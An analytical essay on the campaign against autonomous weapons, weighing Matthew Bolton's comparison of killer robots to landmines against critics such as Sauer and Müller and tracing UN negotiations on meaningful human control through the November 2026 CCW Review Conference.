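If killer robots result from political choices, governments can decide against them. Defenders of these weapons often reply that rivals will build them anyway. Bolton and Cayman Mitchell, a recent Pace graduate, addressed this argument in *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots*, an August 2014 essay for E-International Relations.

The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that the growing power of Athens frightened Sparta and made war inevitable. Modern "realist" scholars draw on him when they argue that states have to arm because no higher authority will protect them. Bolton and Mitchell counter with *Lysistrata*, a comedy by Thucydides' contemporary Aristophanes. In the play, the women of the warring cities refuse to sleep with the men until they make peace, and they seize the Athenian treasury. The men expect the women to be grateful for their protection,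 but Lysistrata shows that this protection itself endangers the women.

The essay is about norms of protection, or shared ideas about who needs protecting, from whom, and who decides. Bolton and Mitchell say that people who call killer robots inevitable direct fear towards an enemy and away from the weapon. They add that officials find this easier when few others are in the room. All 18 experts invited to speak at the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, were men, and the organisers told campaigners there were "no suitable women".

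The landmine treaty supports Bolton and Mitchell, since most of the world's governments gave up a weapon that their rivals could keep. Dunley's history is less encouraging. Britain wanted to ban naval mines in 1907, but Germany and the United States resisted, and the resulting weak agreement broke down soon after war began in 1914. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, called mines "a hellish device" but by that October had ordered their use "on a Napoleonic scale". Dunley concludes that moral agreement is not enough. The weapon's drawbacks must also outweigh its usefulness, and states need enough transparency to trust one another. The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty by countries that fear Russia fit Dunley's conclusion better than Bolton and Mitchell's argument.

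### Three weapons compared

The likeness between mines and killer robots depends on who chooses the victim and when. With a tripwire mine, a soldier chooses the place and sets the wire, and nobody decides anything after that. The victim is whoever walks into the wire. It could be an enemy the same night or a child forty years later. The danger is confined to the ground near the mine, but it lasts until the mine goes off or breaks down, or a deminer finds it.

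An anti-vehicle mine with sensors is more selective. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, describes the PARM, a German mine that uses 1980s technology. It stands on a tripod beside a road and fires an armour-piercing warhead into the side of a passing tank. A sensor measures how much light passes through a thin fibre-optic trigger cable. A car can drive over the cable safely, but a tank squeezes or breaks it, which fires the mine. The designers choose the type of target and the soldier chooses the road, but nobody chooses the particular vehicle. The mine covers one strip of road and switches itself off after a set time, but nobody can switch it off remotely before then.

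A drone that picks its own targets searches for anything that matches a profile its makers have defined, such as the signal of an enemy radar or the shape of a tank, and attacks when its sensors find a match. A commander decides where and for how long it may search. One Israeli model that hunts radars can stay in the air for up to nine hours, so the commander's last decision may come hours before the strike, and the drone may hit something that was far from the area at launch.

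In all three cases, people set the conditions in advance and nobody picks out the individual victim, so Bolton's comparison holds on the point he cares about most. It is weaker on the harm that follows. The injuries he saw in Afghanistan and Laos happened because explosives stayed in the ground for decades. A drone that searches for nine hours leaves no explosives behind unless it crashes without exploding. It is dangerous mainly because it can search a large area. The suffering of mine survivors is therefore good evidence against long-lasting weapons, but much weaker evidence against weapons that search for targets.

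### Does a mine select anything?

Sauer, a German researcher on military uses of AI, does not count the tripwire mine as an autonomous weapon. He argues that it is either on or off, and that because it does not select targets, it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. This is why most states have banned it. A mine like the PARM does select targets, though crudely. On this view, the landmine treaty dealt with a weapon that could not discriminate, so it offers little guidance on weapons that can.

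A rival history links killer robots to guided weapons instead of landmines. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces autonomy in American weapons back eight decades through homing torpedoes, a radar-guided bomb first used in 1945 and heat-seeking missiles. With some later munitions, a person selects a group of vehicles and the weapon releases several smaller munitions over it, each of which finds its own vehicle. These weapons resemble a target-seeking drone more closely than a tripwire does. But a person still picks the ship or the group of vehicles, usually shortly before the strike. A drone that searches for hours removes that step, which makes it closer to a mine in this respect.

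Bolton's summary of his book does not answer the objection directly, and by using the word "precursor" he concedes some difference. One possible reply is that selection comes in degrees, since even a simple pressure mine will go off under a man but not under a mouse. The philosopher Vincent Müller agrees that autonomy is a matter of degree, but in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) he uses this point against the campaign, arguing that it makes it very hard to say which weapons a ban would cover. This becomes harder still as Bolton counts more weapons as forerunners of killer robots.

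### Better sensors

Sauer also argues that more autonomy can make some weapons safer. The PARM might fire at a heavy civilian truck if a pebble stuck in its tyre pressed hard on one point of the cable. Sauer imagines a successor with an added camera, heat sensor and microphone. It would fire only if a vehicle weighed as much as a tank and looked, sounded and gave off heat like a Russian T-72. Soldiers could turn it off remotely. Anti-vehicle mines are legal, and if armies are going to use them anyway, this successor would be better than the PARM.

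Bolton comes closest to answering this when he argues that people learn to fool sensors. Vietnamese soldiers sent animals down the trail, left bags of urine beside devices meant to detect human bodies, and played recordings of engines next to microphones. The bombers then attacked places where there were no guerrillas. Sauer accepts that an enemy could trick a weapon's camera, perhaps making the weapon fire at a minivan, and suggests keeping the cable as a check. A combination of four sensors is harder to fool than a single microphone, and decoys also deceive human pilots. Bolton's examples are a good reason to distrust promises of perfect accuracy, but they do not show that machines would make more mistakes than soldiers.

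The exemptions in the cluster munitions treaty are also a problem for Bolton's argument, because the drafters treated the ability to select a target as one reason to allow a weapon, and campaigners still celebrate the treaty.

Bolton and Sauer disagree less about what to do than about history. In 2021 Bolton co-wrote a paper that called for a ban on certain autonomous weapons and a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Sauer thinks a blanket ban is impossible, but he also wants a binding rule on human control. To him, human control means that operators can foresee what the weapon will do, take back control, and be held responsible afterwards. His improved mine might meet that rule, but it would probably not satisfy Bolton's colleague Peter Asaro, a co-founder of ICRAC, who told Bolton that people have "the right not to be killed by a machine".

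### Could killer robots reduce harm?

Müller makes the broader claim that autonomous weapons would probably reduce human suffering in war overall. He says the law already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and whether a robot can comply is a question of fact. A commander can also make some judgments in advance, for instance by sending a drone to a stretch of ocean where only enemy warships are likely to be. Müller conceded in 2016 that machines could identify tanks and submarines much more easily than individual fighters. Sensors have improved since then, but whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender depends on more than how he looks. The argument that autonomous weapons would reduce harm is therefore much stronger for those aimed at ships and tanks than for those aimed at people.

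The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could one day behave more ethically than soldiers, because they would not feel fear, lust or a desire for revenge. Bolton and Mitchell reply that this repeats an old prejudice that treats emotion as feminine and unreliable, and machines as rational. They may be right about the prejudice, but robots might still kill fewer civilians. Other scholars they cite give a better reply, which is that machines would also lack empathy and mercy. A robot that would not massacre a village in anger would still do so if ordered to. Bolton has no real answer to the claim about total deaths, though Müller's version of that claim is a forecast, qualified with "probably".

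Asaro's right would settle the matter whatever the numbers were, but its basis is disputed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow observes in *Robots and respect* that the strongest version of the argument requires the robot itself to be the killer. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, its use is disrespectful largely because of convention. Sparrow thinks this still justifies a ban. Bolton should be comfortable with this, since his essay on nuclear weapons argued that campaigners build a stigma rather than discover one. But it means governments have to be persuaded to share the convention.

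Bolton's remaining argument concerns responsibility. He describes the whole history, from mines to drones, as one of "efforts to avoid responsibility for violence". Müller thinks autonomous weapons would make it easier to hold people to account. He allows that some deaths might be nobody's fault, but says we accept this with bridges and medicines as long as their makers take due care. The comparison is weak in one respect, because patients and travellers expect to benefit from the risk, whereas a civilian under an enemy drone gets nothing from it.

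The Marine Corps Association's *drone delivered minefields* proposes that drones lay mines at exact coordinates and keep digital logs, with a person authorising each activation. Investigators could then find out who armed a particular mine, which they can rarely do with old minefields, but that person would still not have known who was going to step on it.

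## The killer robots campaign and the UN talks

Bolton's part in the campaign began with Article 36, which in March 2012 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Bolton's CV and Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* both describe this as the first such call by a non-governmental organisation. Whether this is right depends on how one counts ICRAC, which had urged governments to discuss a prohibition since its founding in 2009. Boillot (2013) notes in *Killer Robots* that Article 36's staff belonged to ICRAC, and Bolton worked with both groups.

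The Stop Killer Robots campaign launched in London in April 2013, with a human-shaped robot handing out stickers in Parliament Square. That month, Bolton urged the United States to adopt a moratorium in an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, was asking all governments to do the same.

In November 2013 Bolton delivered ICRAC's first statement to the CCW. He offered delegates technical advice and told them that more than 80 per cent of ICRAC's members had doctorates or law degrees, and that over 270 computer scientists, engineers and other specialists from 37 countries had signed its call for a ban. ICRAC's written recommendations asked for a formal group of experts, five days of talks instead of three, and a mandate that covered weapons designed to injure people or destroy equipment, as well as those designed to kill. The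 CCW agreed to informal talks in 2014. ICRAC urged states to agree a year later to start negotiations, which the CCW has still not done.

### Scholars as campaigners

Bolton and Cayman Mitchell study this period in "When Scientists Become Activists", a chapter of the 2020 volume on humanitarian disarmament that Bolton co-edited. They argue that academic work and diplomacy on autonomous weapons shaped each other, rejecting the common view that scientists establish the facts and politicians then decide what to do about them. ICRAC's members moved quickly from academic obscurity to the centre of a global campaign and persuaded diplomats to address their concerns, but dealing with diplomats also changed ICRAC.

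The signatories' scientific credentials gave delegates a reason to listen to the 2013 statement. It began with the limits of the technology and ended with a moral conclusion: "Decisions about the application of violent force must not be delegated to machines." Roboticists have special authority on whether a sensor can tell a soldier from a farmer, but not on whether delegating the decision is wrong. Campaigners benefited considerably from having the same people make both the technical and the moral claims.

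Bolton and Mitchell use "gentrification" to describe ICRAC's change from a scholarly collective that cared about how it worked together into a more conventional advocacy organisation. Bolton (2015) began the *ICRAC closing statement to the 2015 UN CCW Expert Meeting* by commending the German ambassador for convening "such distinguished experts". Such courtesy is ordinary at the UN, and a group that wants to be heard there has to learn it. But scholars are useful to a campaign partly because they seem independent of it, and they may seem less independent as they fit in better.

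Bolton was ICRAC's membership secretary, so the chapter is an insider's account. Its least flattering finding is about his own group, which makes that finding easier to believe. The chapter's account of ICRAC's influence has some outside support. The online course *autonomy in weapons systems* credits ICRAC and other worried scientists with prompting Human Rights Watch to form the coalition, which then got the subject onto the CCW's agenda with "extraordinary swiftness". Other scholars stress that the issue gained political traction only after Human Rights Watch adopted it. The two accounts are compatible, since ICRAC had the technical arguments and Human Rights Watch had long experience of getting weapons banned.

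### Does the landmine model fit?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer make the most developed criticism of the campaign's strategy in their 2021 article "How (not) to stop the killer robots". Both want binding rules, and Sauer is a member of ICRAC, but they think the campaign copied its predecessors too closely. They compare it with the campaign against landmines and with the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted under the CCW before the weapons were in general use.

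Their main point is that autonomy is a function, not an object like a landmine. Almost any weapon can be given some autonomy, and the same drone may need an operator for one task but not for another. An autonomous drone can also look just like a remotely controlled one. Landmine campaigners could show people who had lost legs, and opponents of laser weapons could ask diplomats to imagine going blind, but an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as any other drone. This makes it hard to define what a ban covers and to stigmatize autonomous weapons.

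Rosert and Sauer also criticise the campaign's early emphasis on the claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. That argument worked against landmines because a pressure mine can never tell them apart, but a robot might, and the case for a ban would weaken as sensors improved. They recommend arguing instead that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. Better technology would not weaken this argument but, like Asaro's, it persuades only people who share the principle.

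They also recommend that states write a duty of human control into law instead of trying to ban a category of weapon. They advise supporters to stay in the CCW and challenge its consensus rule, which is a tradition, not a treaty requirement.

The first of these was less of a departure than it sounds. Boillot explains that Article 36 was already presenting its proposed ban in April 2013 as part of a wider obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that the campaign had begun to move in this direction by 2019. The second looks difficult. Either the states that benefit from the veto would have to accept being outvoted, or the majority would have to outvote them and risk their leaving.

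Rosert and Sauer had a practical reason for keeping the talks in Geneva. They thought a new forum would need about a third of the world's states, including some influential ones, and only 30 CCW members then supported the campaign's call for a ban. They also saw no "champion state" to lead the effort, as Canada had on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. The numbers have since changed a great deal, but Rosert and Sauer's point about definition has held up better, and it affects every version of the treaty that Bolton has supported.

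### A treaty on human control

Bolton set out his version in January 2021, as director of Pace's International Disarmament Institute, in a paper for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. His five co-authors included Laura Nolan, a software engineer in ICRAC, and Ryan Gariepy, co-founder of a robotics company. The paper followed three discussions in late 2020 with diplomats, academics and people from industry. It started from 11 voluntary principles that CCW members had adopted in 2019, which contain the terms "human responsibility" and "human-machine interaction" but not "meaningful human control".

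The authors try to make that phrase precise enough to apply. Control has to last from the moment someone activates the weapon until the attack ends or is called off. During that time an operator must supervise the attack, know what the weapon is doing, have a reliable communications link to it and enough time to decide, and be able to switch it off. They suggest at least one operator for each weapon. Where software proposes targets, operators must know how it tends to fail, and the system's design must counteract automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and ignore evidence against it. Weapons that people cannot control in this way would be illegal.

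There is an exception for point defences such as anti-missile systems, which may have only seconds to react. They would need a routine mode in which nothing fires until a person confirms it. In automatic mode, a responsible person would have to watch continuously and be able to interrupt. This is a sensible concession, but the wording doesn't make clear whether an automatic gun guarding a base against approaching people would also qualify. The Red Cross, civil society groups and many governments now want to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, which would include such a gun, as well as those that operate without meaningful human control.

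These rules would forbid much of what makes autonomy attractive to armies. Requiring one operator per weapon rules out a swarm directed by a single soldier. Requiring a communications link is a bigger problem, because an enemy can jam it, which is why a drone that can finish its attack after losing contact is useful. The radar-hunting drone described earlier, which can search for nine hours, would be lawful only if somebody followed it the whole time. Bolton and his co-authors would presumably accept all this as the purpose of the treaty, but it means they are asking governments to give up more than a few exotic machines.

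The authors did not expect companies to solve the problem through voluntary codes, because governments are the customers and decide what to order. They wanted a new CCW protocol and called on the Alliance for Multilateralism, a loose group of about 40 states, to lead the effort. They also warned that the consensus rule gives a veto "to the most intransigent", and that more ambitious states might eventually turn to the General Assembly or to a separate process like those on landmines and cluster munitions.

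### The sunken ship

The 2021 paper briefly suggested that a treaty might oblige states to provide remedies for victims. Bolton returned to this in a 2025 report with Hayes and Kube, *Considering Victim Assistance and Remediation Provisions for a Treaty on Killer Robots*. Stop Killer Robots funded the research, which is a reason for caution about findings that favour the campaign, but the report's main criticism is that campaigners as well as diplomats had neglected the subject for years. Treaties on other weapons, most recently the TPNW, had covered it for almost three decades.

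Bolton presented the report at the UN in New York that May. In *Statement on Security in Open informal consultations at UN GA*, Bolton (2025) asked who would be responsible for the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship. He also asked how civilians injured by an autonomous drone would get medical care and rehabilitation, and how anyone would prosecute those responsible.

Suppose an unmanned boat searching a strait for enemy warships mistakes a tanker for one and sinks it, and oil washes up in a country that has no part in the war. A state that breaks the laws of war owes compensation, but an honest mistake after reasonable precautions may not break them. It is also hard to establish what went wrong in this case. If a human crew had fired, investigators could ask what the captain saw and believed, but the commander who launched the boat never saw the tanker. Several governments have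 pointed out that it may also be difficult to convict an operator for something a machine did unpredictably, or to hold its programmers liable in a civil court.

Copying the TPNW's rules would not help much either. The main duty would fall on the coastal country, which did not cause the harm, and nobody would have that duty for oil that stays on the high seas. Bolton therefore warns diplomats not to "copy and paste" provisions from other treaties. He suggests they look at environmental law, the convention on the rights of people with disabilities and the UN fund for torture victims, and make sure new provisions do not weaken existing duties.

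The example shows that somebody can suffer serious damage that nobody is obliged to repair. It is less convincing as evidence that autonomy is the cause. If sailors had sunk the tanker by mistake with an ordinary torpedo, the beaches would be just as dirty and the coastal country might still have no claim. Autonomy does make fault harder to prove, which is an argument for a duty to help that does not depend on proving fault. But it is not obvious why victims of a robot boat should have a right to that help and victims of a torpedo should not.

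Bolton concedes that autonomous weapons have had few victims so far and that a successful treaty might keep the number low. He argues for deciding now who pays because some states and armed groups would stay outside any treaty, and because agreement would be easier before a particular government has to pay.

### The General Assembly takes up the subject

The meeting that Bolton addressed, on 12 and 13 May 2025, was the General Assembly's first on autonomous weapons. The Assembly had voted to hold it the previous December by 166 to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. Officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen that do not belong to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

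Bolton told the meeting that the CCW's experts had not yet discussed several matters, including help for victims, and that being able to raise them in New York showed the forum's potential value. Acheson (2025), in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them*, reports that several states and campaign groups made concrete suggestions on victim assistance and environmental clean-up. Delegates also discussed the use of such weapons by police and border guards, and bias in the data the weapons rely on. Malawi warned of killing driven by hatred based on skin colour, gender and race. The CCW deals with the laws of war, so it covers little of what police do in peacetime.

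Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States objected to the wider discussion as a parallel track, and Australia, speaking for 21 states, said that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards." Acheson, who favours a ban, says several of the objectors had systematically blocked progress in Geneva. The worry about duplication may have been sincere, since a treaty written without the main military powers might not bind any of them. But by then the CCW had been discussing the subject for 11 years without a substantive result.

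### The expert text of September 2026

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) records that the CCW's expert group was supposed to agree on the "elements of an instrument", preferably by the end of 2025, without deciding beforehand what kind of instrument it would be. "Instrument" can mean a treaty or a declaration with no legal force, and this vagueness allowed everyone to agree.

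The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, states that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the rest. The text no longer refers to design and development, to ethics, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It covers only the laws of war, whereas an earlier version covered all international law.

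The cuts particularly affect Bolton's proposals. A communications link and an off switch have to be built in, so a text that leaves out design omits the stage at which human control becomes possible. An operator who can't predict what a weapon will do is not really controlling it. Narrowing the law that applies removes most of the human rights and environmental law on which Bolton wanted to base help for victims.

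Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By then 76 states had said they wanted to begin. Seventy of them were CCW members, more than half of the convention's 128 parties and over a third of the world's countries. That is well past the threshold Rosert and Sauer had in mind, though their condition also included influential governments.

### Five days in Geneva

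The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had also pushed for a protocol on cluster munitions twenty years earlier. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was about to leave office, had called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The argument for acting quickly was that armies were already using such weapons sporadically and would be much less willing to give them up once they depended on them. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

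Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The fullest account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority backed the seven countries' proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and others wanted the new document mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law.

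The majority gave way in stages on Friday night. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then that presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. On Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the target.

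Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia and the United States have long maintained that the existing laws of war are enough if states apply them properly, and American officials have argued that more precise weapons could spare civilians. According to the Associated Press, the two countries take this position because they are developing these weapons and want fewer restrictions. Governments that doubt the value of a treaty also ask how anyone would verify compliance. This is their strongest objection, and it follows from what Rosert and Sauer said about autonomy. Verification would be harder than it is for mines, which an inspector can count in a warehouse, because a software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one overnight.

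Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for the result, but in the account of the final hours Russia, not the United States, refuses particular words. American responsibility is clearer in September, when Human Rights Watch names the United States among those who insisted on cuts.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass could be half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Nakamitsu's view has some merit, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while this one covers the instrument itself and sets a date. But it does not require the instrument to be binding or to prohibit anything, and any member can still veto the result in 2028.

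The majority could now leave Geneva and negotiate elsewhere, as foreseen in the 2021 paper and as Løvold urges. According to Rosert and Sauer, only 25 states had backed Sweden's declaration on cluster munitions when Norway invited governments to Oslo, a third as many as now want negotiations on autonomous weapons. Norway was not among the seven sponsors this time. The General Assembly could also vote to set up talks, as it did for the TPNW. Much would then depend on the 21 states for which Australia spoke in 2025, and on whether the events of the night of 20 November have changed their minds about leaving Geneva.
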